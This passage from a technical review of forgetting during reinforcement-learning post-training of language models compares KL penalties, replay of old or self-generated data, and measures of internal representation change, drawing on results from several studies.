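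An old-to-new KL has a practical advantage, because the old model's answers can be generated once, before training begins. A new-to-old KL on old prompts needs fresh answers from the policy throughout the run. Both need old-task prompts, which developers may lack or be unable to keep for privacy reasons. Luo and colleagues therefore replaced the KL in their method with a penalty on changes to selected weights.

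### Results for GRPO with the penalty

Luo and colleagues say that the usual penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. They tested it on MRCL, their sequence of five recent visual tasks. The table shows average percent accuracy on those tasks.

| Qwen3-VL size | KL penalty | Just after training on each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
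| 2 billion | Yes | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 billion | No | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | Yes | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

With the penalty, final accuracy was higher for the larger model and lower for the smaller one, but the drop in accuracy after training was at least 40% smaller for both. The smaller model may have lost less only because it had learned less. The larger model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it, so its smaller drop is better evidence of retention.

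The final averages also depend heavily on one task, finding routes through a grid. The penalty raised the larger model's score on that task from 15.3% to 32.7% and lowered the smaller model's from 17.1% to 4.4%. Across the other four tasks, it changed the average by less than one point for either model. These results are too uneven to show that the penalty is either useless or reliable.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the KL penalty in their single-task runs, with weights from 0.001 to 0.01. The table compares the largest loss on any single benchmark. The Qwen runs without the penalty used weight decay unless otherwise marked in the table.

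| Model and trained task | GRPO without KL | GRPO with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, medical images | −31.4% (−67.4% without weight decay) | −36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, visual puzzles | −25.8% | −7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, navigation | −15.0% | −14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, medical images | −8.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, visual puzzles | −28.5% | −9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-1B, medical images | −56.6% | −25.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, medical images | −13.4% | −52.7% |

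At 8 billion parameters, GRPO with KL was the strongest of the existing methods that learned the tasks well enough for comparison. Its advantage over GRPO without KL was large on the puzzles and negligible on the other two tasks. These experiments trained without weight decay by default, so weight decay may explain part of the difference.

In the two smaller model families, the penalty more than halved the worst loss for InternVL but almost quadrupled it for Gemma. Each figure comes from a single run, and Kumar and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for these models. The Gemma result may therefore be unusual, but together with the 36% loss in the smallest Qwen model, it means the penalty can't replace testing other skills.

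### How KL can predict forgetting without preventing it

These results seem to conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting very well, which suggests that penalizing it should help. But they measured the divergence in runs without a KL penalty, and a penalty can change which weights move as well as how far they move.

Suppose the reward depends equally on two weights. The first has a strong effect on the text for the current task, and the second has a strong effect on the text for an old task. For weight changes $a$ and $b$, let the KL be

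$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4a^2 + b^2) \ \text{on the current task and} \ \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + 4b^2) \ \text{on the old task.}$$

| Run | Change in weights $(a, b)$ | Reward gain $a + b$ | Current-task KL | Old-task KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, no penalty | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Longer run, no penalty | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Least current-task KL for a gain of 0.20 | (0.04, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.052 |

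Without a penalty, both weights move together, so the current-task KL predicts the old-task KL perfectly. When a penalty is added, relying more on the second weight gives the same reward with the smallest penalty. This reduces the current-task KL by about a third but doubles the change on the old task.

A penalty can also make the policy move less overall, which reduces both divergences. Its effect on old skills depends on which of these changes is larger. That could explain why the penalty helps some models and harms others, although none of these studies measured both divergences in matched runs with and without the penalty.

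The relationship can also differ between tasks, which Shenfeld and colleagues' curve could not show because it covers only one task. KL could then rank runs correctly within each task without giving one safe limit for all tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually made little difference, which also fits this account. If a policy stays close to its starting point while learning a task, there is little drift for the penalty to correct.

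### Skills the reference model never had

The penalty can fail even on prompts from the current task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked how often language models solved individual problems during reinforcement learning. They defined the *unrecovered loss* on a problem as the gap between the model's best success rate so far and its current one. If a model's success rate rises from 20% to 80% and then drops to 50%, its unrecovered loss is 30 points, and it has kept the other 30 points it gained.

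In one run without a KL penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 28.2 points on mathematics problems by this measure but lost 17.5 of them. Noise in the checkpoint scores may inflate both figures, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The average success rate still rose by 10.7 points, so the ordinary learning curve would not have shown the losses.

A KL penalty toward the original model does not directly protect a solution the policy discovered during training, and it discourages the policy from keeping a solution that the original model almost never wrote. Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On programming, where the original model could already solve most of the problems it would ever solve in 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability. On mathematics, where the original model had more left to learn, the penalty was less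 effective than replaying earlier successful answers.

They also tested whether the penalty would allow faster training. On mathematics, GRPO without KL collapsed at learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6 \times 10^{-6}$, and adding the penalty did not consistently prevent the collapse. The penalty reduced both gains and losses, so a low unrecovered loss under KL may partly be because the model learned less.

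Periodically replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy, as PPG does before each auxiliary phase, allows the penalty to protect recently learned skills. But each new copy also contains any damage that has already occurred, so small amounts of damage can accumulate from one reference model to the next.

### What a full KL penalty holds in place

A KL penalty on whole answers also preserves the reference model's mistakes. Let $Z_{\text{ref}}$ and $Z_\theta$ be the probabilities that the reference model and the policy answer a prompt correctly. Let $\pi^+$ be a model's distribution over correct answers only, and $\pi^-$ its distribution over incorrect ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues split the old-to-new KL into

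$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, Z_\theta) + Z_{\text{ref}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta^+) + (1 - Z_{\text{ref}})\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^- \,\|\, \pi_\theta^-),$$

where the first term compares only the chances of being right or wrong. That term penalizes any change in accuracy, including an improvement. The last term penalizes the policy for making different mistakes. Only the middle term protects the variety of correct answers.

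They calculate how much accuracy the penalty costs when it uses the same prompts as the reward, as the usual penalty does. For a reference model that is right with probability $q$, the best policy under a new-to-old KL is right with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If $q$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is right only 40% of the time. The corresponding figure for an old-to-new KL is 45%. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 raises these to 99.98% and 92%.

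At the weights Kumar and colleagues used, a new-to-old KL penalty on such a prompt should, in theory, barely reduce performance at the optimum. The penalty can still slow learning before the policy gets close to that optimum, and the formula does not account for the limits of a real network.

To avoid this drawback, Wang, Lu and colleagues keep only the comparison between correct answers. Their method, CoKL, trains the policy on correct answers that the old model wrote before the chat stage. A second term lowers the probability of correct answers the policy already gives, so that the method does not optimize for higher accuracy on the old prompts. If none of the policy's answers in a group of eight is correct, the second term is zero, and training on the stored answers moves the policy back toward solving the problem.

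CoKL retained about as much mathematical performance as the full old-to-new KL, scoring 72, 75 and 46 on the relative scale for the three model sizes. Its chat scores of 101, 101 and 104 were 2 to 8 points higher than those of the full KL. Constraining incorrect answers therefore seems to have added little protection. Adding an explicit penalty for falling below the old accuracy did not consistently help either.

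In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, almost all of the retention came from training on the stored answers. Removing that term lowered the mathematics score from 75 to 4, while removing the second term lowered it only to 73. Without the second term, only ordinary supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers remains, so a KL penalty and replay are nearly the same here.

### Setting the weight by gradient size

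How strongly a penalty affects an update depends on its weight $\beta$ and on the sizes of the penalty's gradient and the main gradient. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) set the weight at every step so that the weighted penalty's gradient was one-tenth as long as the main gradient. The penalty was an old-to-new KL on the inputs in each training batch. Their model has 26 billion parameters and fills in blocks of text over several passes, while most language models write one token at a time.

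Before scaling, the anchor's gradient ranged from 0.22 to 47.8 times the length of the main gradient. Keeping the ratio at one-tenth therefore required weights from about 0.45 down to 0.002, a 216-fold range within one run. If one-tenth was the right target, a fixed weight would have been far too weak at some steps or far too strong at others. The two gradients also had a negative inner product on 38% of steps, so the anchor often opposed the main objective.

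One drawback of a fixed ratio is that the anchor contributes the same share of the update however far the policy has drifted. The gradient of an ordinary KL penalty, by contrast, tends to grow as the policy drifts, so the penalty resists further drift more strongly. ADAPT's rule for adjusting the weight also responds directly to drift.

The anchor's measured benefit is hard to interpret. Without the anchor, training on tool use lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by 0.71 points when the model reasoned before answering. With the anchor, accuracy was 0.27 points above the original model's. Tool-use accuracy was almost the same in both runs, at 88.6% without the anchor and 88.4% with it.

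But the anchored run also lost some guidance from teacher models, because Lu and colleagues removed the mathematics and tool-use teachers to save memory. In the run without the anchor, a teacher supplied guidance when every attempt by the student had failed and the teacher had succeeded. This happened in only 0.6% of tool-use groups and 1.8% of mathematics groups, so losing the guidance may not have mattered much, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the anchor's. On mathematics, the two runs differed by less than one point, whereas runs of a related recipe with different random seeds differed by more than two.

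### Dropping the penalty or moving it to other inputs

Luo and colleagues cite DAPO and GSPO as recipes that drop the KL term to let the policy learn more freely. Computing the term also takes time, because the reference model must process the policy's new answers. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, each GRPO step with KL took 37% longer than a GSPO step.

The 4-billion-parameter model was about 4 points more accurate on Luo and colleagues' five tasks after training with GSPO and no KL penalty than with GRPO and a KL penalty, because the extra learning outweighed the extra forgetting. A developer who cares only about those tasks might reasonably choose GSPO without the penalty, but this comparison does not show that dropping the penalty is safe for other skills.

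Another option is to keep the penalty but measure it on the inputs used to produce the outputs that need protection. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains one language model to choose actions and to evaluate them in words. The same model also helps produce targets for the written evaluations and revises proposed actions, but it isn't trained specifically for either task. In every run, training eventually damaged the model so badly that its score fell to zero.

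Two KL terms, one for each untrained function and measured on that function's own inputs, prevented the collapse. They kept the outputs close to the initial model's and allowed training to continue for longer. The extra training brought little improvement, so the default method omits the terms and stops training before the damage becomes serious. Choosing inputs by function in this way requires knowing in advance which functions matter.

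When the outputs at risk are harder to list, the KL penalty can be measured on general conversations instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, added a KL term on ordinary chat data to 1% of the samples in a supervised training run. The model stayed within 0.03 nats of the original on held-out conversations and kept its ability to reason before answering, which the same training without the KL term had weakened. At that divergence, Luo and colleagues' bound would guarantee nothing for 500-token answers, so a penalty may protect a skill even at divergences well above those where the bound gives a guarantee.

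## Mixing old or self-generated data into training

Adding a KL term on general conversations is already a form of replay, because some of the training inputs then have nothing to do with the reward. Replay can add any of these to a reinforcement-learning batch:

- A next-token loss on old text, which trains the policy to give that text a high probability.
- A KL loss on old inputs, which keeps the policy's predictions close to the reference model's, whichever token comes next in the text.
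- Further rewarded tasks, in which the policy writes new answers to old prompts and a checker scores them.

### PPO-ptx and GPT-3's lost skills

OpenAI used a next-token loss in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that PPO made the model more helpful but worse at several standard tests. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, maximizes

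$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first expectation is the reward with the usual KL penalty, measured on customers' prompts. The second is the next-token term on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Training used the weights $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$, with eight pretraining examples per reinforcement-learning episode.

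The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model on sentence completion (HellaSwag), reading comprehension (SQuADv2 and DROP) and French-to-English translation. "With examples" means the prompt included solved examples of the task.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
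| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay fully restored HellaSwag and recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation. On DROP without examples it recovered only 15% of the loss. Much of that damage probably came before reinforcement learning, because a model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 on the same test. (That model trained on the demonstrations for longer than the one PPO started from, so the comparison is rough.)

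Replay also reversed some of the gains from reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, PPO raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, but with PPO-ptx the share was 30%. The largest model kept most of its gain. Training on internet text may have brought the misconceptions back, since it contains many of them.

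Ouyang and colleagues also tried to repair the smallest model with a stronger KL penalty and no replay. Even at 100 times the default weight, the penalty did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty used the original GPT-3 as its reference model, so a damaged reference can't explain the failure. The inputs more likely explain it, since the penalty covered only customers' prompts while replay covered general text. But the two methods also used different losses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

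### Predicting old text or preserving predictions

The difference between a next-token loss and a KL loss matters most when the replayed text doesn't come from the model's own training data. If the policy and the reference model both give a token a probability of 0.7, the KL loss has zero gradient. The next-token loss still pushes the token's score up by 0.3 if that token comes next in the text, and down by 0.7 if a different token does.

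If the reference model wrote the text, the token appears 70% of the time and these pushes cancel on average, so the next-token loss is a noisier version of the KL loss. But if the text comes from elsewhere and the token appears only half the time, the average push is 0.2 downward, and training moves the policy away from a prediction it was supposed to keep.

Marek and colleagues saw this in supervised training. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The model's original training data is not public, so they replayed text from another developer's dataset. This almost eliminated forgetting with a KL loss, but with a next-token loss the model forgot more than it did with no replay.

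They also had the model generate its own replay data. An instruction-tuned model normally needs a prompt, and a representative set of prompts is hard to collect, so they gave it only the marker that begins a document. It produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract, a fairy tale and Python code. A KL loss on this text worked as well as one on the substitute data. In a separate test, they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model and then trained it on mathematics. Forgetting was lowest with KL losses on real and self-generated text, and only slightly higher with the next-token loss.

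Replay stops working when a network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a 6-million-parameter model, mainly on English, then trained both on Spanish with a KL loss on self-generated text. The copy pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the copy pretrained on 17,000 could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. In related tests, a strong KL loss kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target for Spanish within 100 passes through the data. This limit could matter in practice, because some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. However, learning to solve one kind of problem may need less capacity than learning a language.

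Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but eventually each halving doubled the steps needed to learn the new data and brought no further benefit. Replay allowed a high rate without the usual forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning. On their two smaller models, PPO without pretraining text diverged at every learning rate above about $8 \times 10^{-6}$, and PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the rate.

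### Old tasks with their own rewards

When a program can check an old skill, the developer can add that skill to the reward. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about images while replaying other visual data. This included locating objects, which earned a reward, and reading text in pictures. They compared several ways of choosing the mixture:

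- Reasoning-only training uses no replay.
- A proportional mix samples each dataset according to its size.
- A uniform mix samples every dataset equally often.
- A coreset is a limited subset of the old data, here half the size of the reasoning data.

The paper's own method, RECAP, samples uniformly but changes the weight of each objective during training. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks and the average of all nine.

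| Training | LISA (outlining objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MathVerse (mathematics) | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning-only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 52.9 |
| Proportional mix | 66.8 | 37.6 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| Uniform mix | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 | 51.6 |
| Coreset | 64.8 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 37.6 | 53.5 |
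| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 | 54.7 |

Reasoning-only training lowered just two of the nine scores, LISA and OCRBench v2. Every mixture protected the LISA score. But the three mixtures with fixed weights scored lower than reasoning-only training on OCRBench v2, even though the replay data included text-reading examples. They also scored 3 to 6 points lower on MathVerse. The text-reading examples came from an outside dataset, so they may have caused the same problem as the substitute text in Marek and colleagues' test.

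RECAP sets its weights by comparing each objective's recent losses with slightly older ones. Let $\mu_k$ be the average loss of objective $k$ over the latest window of steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ its average over the window before, and $\sigma_k$ a measure of how much it varied across both. With $K$ objectives, the weight is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \tilde\mu_k}.$$

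An objective gets more weight if its loss is still falling or is unstable. For example, a reward for correct formatting soon stops improving, so weight shifts from it to the reward for correct answers.

The temperature $T$ was 5, which keeps the weights close together. Late in training, Phan and colleagues measured an instability of about 0.3 for the accuracy reward and almost zero for formatting, and neither reward was still improving much. If these were the only two objectives, their weights would be 1.03 and 0.97. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a gain of almost 5 points on MathVerse over the uniform mix. Larger differences early in training may have contributed, and so may chance, since the scores are reported without error ranges.

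The rule can also put less weight on a skill that is getting worse than on one that has not changed, which is awkward for a method meant to prevent forgetting. If the loss on an old skill doubles from one window to the next, the first part of its score falls to 0.5 and the second rises to about 0.24, for a total of 0.74. A skill that has not changed scores 1.

Replaying old tasks can improve a model without reducing forgetting. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of related reasoning tasks. During each new task, their method replaced some of the new prompts with old ones that the model solved only some of the time. Final accuracy was on average 6.4 points higher than with ordinary sequential training. Better learning of the new tasks added 4.9 points and benefits to tasks not yet trained on added 2.4, while slightly worse forgetting subtracted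 0.9. Ordinary sequential training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by only 2.5 points, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

### Forgetting within one dataset

A model can also forget problems from the dataset it is still training on. In GRPO, if the sampled answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward gradient. As the policy improves, easy prompts therefore stop contributing and harder ones start to. Updates for the harder prompts can then damage the answers to the easy ones.

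Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of this changing signal. They saved the successful answers from GRPO runs in six combinations of model and subject, then used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. In all six cases, the original order produced larger peak gains on individual problems but also a larger unrecovered loss (the fall from each problem's best success rate). It also led to lower final accuracy in four of the six. On programming, a Llama model trained in the original order had an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a final accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% when the data was shuffled. The two runs used the same answers, so the order must have caused the difference.

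Shuffling isn't possible during reinforcement learning, because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored successful answers and added a next-token loss on them, with a weight of 0.1. They replayed prompts more often if their recent success rates were low, and less often if they had just been replayed. This reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. The table shows results for four of the eight, in percentage points.

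| Model and task | Accuracy, no replay | Accuracy, replay | Unrecovered loss, no replay | Unrecovered loss, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, mathematics | 34.4 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3B, mathematics | 19.7 | 19.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3B, programming | 60.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3B, letter-arithmetic puzzles | 31.8 | 58.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The puzzles were the exception, but replay helped more there than anywhere else. Without replay, the model largely stopped learning within 150 steps because it no longer found correct answers to learn from. It had little unrecovered loss because it had gained so little. The Llama programming run shows replay's limits better, since its accuracy fell slightly even though it forgot less. Training with replay also stayed stable at the two learning rates at which GRPO alone collapsed.

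*DyJR* (2026) stores recent successes and uses them as a reference distribution. It penalizes the policy for moving away from that distribution, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. This keeps old solutions available without rewarding them a second time.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReMind, a method that stores prompts but not answers. When the policy answers a prompt correctly in all eight attempts, ReMind may add the prompt to a queue. Every five steps, prompts from the queue replace up to 10% of the batch, and the policy answers them again. A prompt leaves the queue if all the new answers are correct and goes to the back if any are wrong. In one run, the policy gave a mix of right and wrong answers in 21% of these reviews.

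Reviews made up about 2% of the training prompts and 3% of the total time. On eight visual benchmarks, they raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 60.3 with GRPO to 64.1. Three more runs with reviews averaged 64.2, so ReMind's result was not a lucky run, though GRPO was run only once. The gain is surprisingly large given that only about one training prompt in 240 was a review with mixed results.

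Most of the gain also did not depend on tracking which prompts the model had mastered. Reviewing prompts chosen at random from those already seen, with the same budget, gave an average of 62.9, about 70% of the gain. The direct evidence on forgetting is more modest. Late in training, the model failed about 155 of 700 validation problems after solving them earlier, compared with about 190 under GRPO.

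Fresh answers have the advantage of matching the current policy. Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared fresh and old answers on ten text tasks. Replay with fresh answers reached 63.3% accuracy, while replay with answers from an earlier policy reached 47.5%, which was worse than the 49.9% without replay. Stored answers usually helped in Shen and colleagues' work, perhaps because the researchers replayed only successes and used a next-token loss. This loss avoids the noisy corrections that policy-gradient methods need for old answers.

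But if the policy no longer solves a prompt at all, every fresh answer fails, the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the review. A stored solution still provides a gradient in that case. A sensible combination would be to review mastered prompts with fresh answers and use stored solutions only for prompts on which every attempt fails.

### A working recipe

Jupiter-N shows how a developer can use replay in a large model, although its training was supervised and did not use a reward. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, started from Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it to use a computer terminal, speak Welsh and understand British customs. Training changed only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). The data combined nine datasets, and three of them served as replay:

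- 8,200 responses from the original model to general chat prompts, some with reasoning and some without.
- About 2,000 of the original model's longer reasoning traces.
- 15,000 examples from the data that NVIDIA had used to train the original model to follow instructions.

Together these made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were so long. Accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%, though the test has only 50 questions. On 55 terminal tasks, success rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed at about 94%, and the model completed slightly fewer harmful requests.

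The full-size model had no matching run without replay, so these results show that the recipe works but not how much of the retention came from replay. Drayson made that comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, although other settings also changed between runs. Training on new data without replay lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7 to 86.1; with replay, it fell only to 88.2. The mathematics score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without replay and to 81.1 with it. The replay data for these runs targeted chat and instruction following, which may be why it didn't help mathematics.

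### Skills outside the replay set, and the cost of replay

The mathematics result supports the obvious objection that no replay dataset can cover every skill a model might lose. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because if a skill appears in one document out of 100,000, a replay set of 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Developers also can't rely on monitoring one fragile skill, since Kumar and colleagues found that the worst-hit benchmark changed from run to run.

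However, replay can sometimes preserve a skill that isn't in the replay set, because skills share weights. Ouyang and colleagues chose their replay weight using SQuADv2 and DROP, but it also restored performance on HellaSwag and reversed most of the loss in translation. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) replays the original model's correct solutions, giving more weight to those the policy has moved further from. Forgetting was at most 4%, even for solutions to questions from a mathematics test not used in training. In a sequence of ten reasoning tasks, Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of task pairs had gradients that pointed in broadly the same direction, so training on one task tended to help the other.

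Much of this evidence involves skills close to the replayed data. Self-generated documents may also miss skills that a model learned after pretraining. A chat model given only a start marker writes articles and code, not conversations. The benchmarks in Marek and colleagues' test would not have shown whether the model still refused harmful requests. Broad text is therefore a reasonable default, but developers should add data for the skills they most need and test skills that the data leaves out.

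Replay also takes time. PPO-ptx doubled InstructGPT's training time. In preliminary tests, using 32 pretraining examples per episode instead of eight improved human ratings but made training several times as long. With only four, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. Methods that replace some new prompts with replayed ones, instead of adding to the total, avoid most of the extra time but train on less new material. ReMind did worse when reviews made up 4% or 10% of the prompts than when they made up 2%.

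Old data may also be impossible to obtain, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data. Drayson chose Nemotron partly because NVIDIA discloses its training data and releases the weights under a permissive license. Self-generated text doesn't require the original data, but someone still has to generate it and check that it covers the right skills.

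## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

The damage described so far appeared in the outputs, as measured by benchmark scores, acceptance lengths and success rates. But the hidden state can change even when an output does not, as in the two-head example. Several groups have compared hidden states and weights before and after reinforcement learning, mostly in runs without a special anchor, and most found small changes. How reassuring this is depends on the measure, because each one ignores some kinds of change.

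### Measures of internal change

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same inputs and record the hidden states in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token or input and one column per coordinate. The common measures are these:

- The *activation cosine* is the cosine of the angle between the two models' hidden states for the same input, averaged over inputs. It ignores length, and a few coordinates with very large values can dominate it.
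- *Alignment by rotation* (orthogonal Procrustes analysis) finds the rotation or reflection $O$ that brings $XO$ closest to $Y$. A score based on $O$ then tells whether each coordinate matches a single coordinate in the other model or a mixture of many. This score ignores how good the fit is, and it stays perfect if two coordinates swap places, which would break a frozen head.
- *Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment) compares the overall arrangement of the points. It ignores rotation and uniform scaling, and gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states vary little.
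- *Nearest-neighbour overlap* takes the $k$ points closest to each point in either model and divides the number of neighbours in both sets by the number in at least one. It also ignores rotation, and it says nothing about how far a lost neighbour has moved.
- A *frozen probe*, fitted on $X$ and applied unchanged to $Y$, tests whether one particular readout still works. Its score is $w \cdot h + b$ for a hidden state $h$, so it ignores every change at right angles to its weights $w$. A refit probe ignores even more, because fitting it again compensates for any reversible linear change.

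After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

### A rotation that breaks a frozen head

Suppose a classifier head has weights (1, 0) and labels a message as spam when its output is positive. Suppose training then rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees.

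| Message | Hidden state before | Hidden state after | Head output before | Head output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Spam | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Not spam | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |
| Not spam | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |

The frozen head now gets two of the four messages wrong, which is no better than guessing, but the CKA is still exactly 1. CKA depends only on the inner products between points within each model, and a rotation $Q$ leaves these unchanged, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$. Every point also keeps its nearest neighbours, and a refit head with weights (0, 1) classifies all four messages correctly. Of the measures that don't involve a head, the activation cosine shows the change most clearly, falling from 1 to 0.

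Reinforcement learning is unlikely to rotate the final hidden state this far without also adjusting the text head, because otherwise the text would break down and the reward would fall. It does not adjust a frozen classifier to match the rotated state.

### Embedding models built on trained backbones

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a backbone trained with RLVR makes a better starting point for an embedding model. They removed the text head, averaged the final hidden states over each text, and trained all the weights on 1.6 million examples to give matching texts similar lists. They used the same recipe on each backbone before and after RLVR.

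The table shows how many points the score changed when the embedding model started from the later backbone. The benchmarks cover many languages (MTEB Multilingual), code (MTEB Code) and searches that require reasoning (BRIGHT). Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Starting backbone | Further training | MTEB Multilingual | MTEB Code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RLVR | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
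| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long RLVR | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | SFT | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

No gap after RLVR exceeded 0.7 points. Chan and colleagues slightly overstate this result by calling the scores statistically identical, because the 0.67-point gain, though small, is more than 20 times its standard deviation across seeds. The contrast with SFT is based on one model pair on one benchmark, since that pair improved slightly on the other two benchmarks.

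These scores show that RLVR left the backbone about as useful for further training as before. They are weak evidence of how frozen heads would perform, because the embedding training changed every weight and so could undo a rotation of the hidden state, much as refitting a probe would.

### Neighbourhoods and coordinates

Chan and colleagues also compared the backbones directly. Their main RLVR example compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after an unusually long RLVR run called ProRL. DeepSeek had produced the starting model by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's reasoning, and that distillation is their SFT example. The inputs were worked solutions to hard competition problems, written by a larger Qwen model. Only 32 solutions in that set passed the correctness check, so the hidden states come from a narrow sample of text.

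Linear CKA stayed high under RLVR and dropped under SFT. A frozen probe for the topic of news articles also carried over better after RLVR. Nearest neighbours changed much more:

| Neighbours per token | SFT | RLVR | RLVR, after embedding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.484 | 0.474 |
| 50 | 0.132 | 0.577 | 0.531 |

An overlap of 0.484 means that a typical token kept six or seven of its ten nearest neighbours, compared with about one after SFT. Chan and colleagues call the change under RLVR irreversible because embedding training did not undo it. But that training was not designed to restore the old neighbours, and another method might do so. Some of the lost neighbours may also have moved very little, if many tokens were almost equally close.

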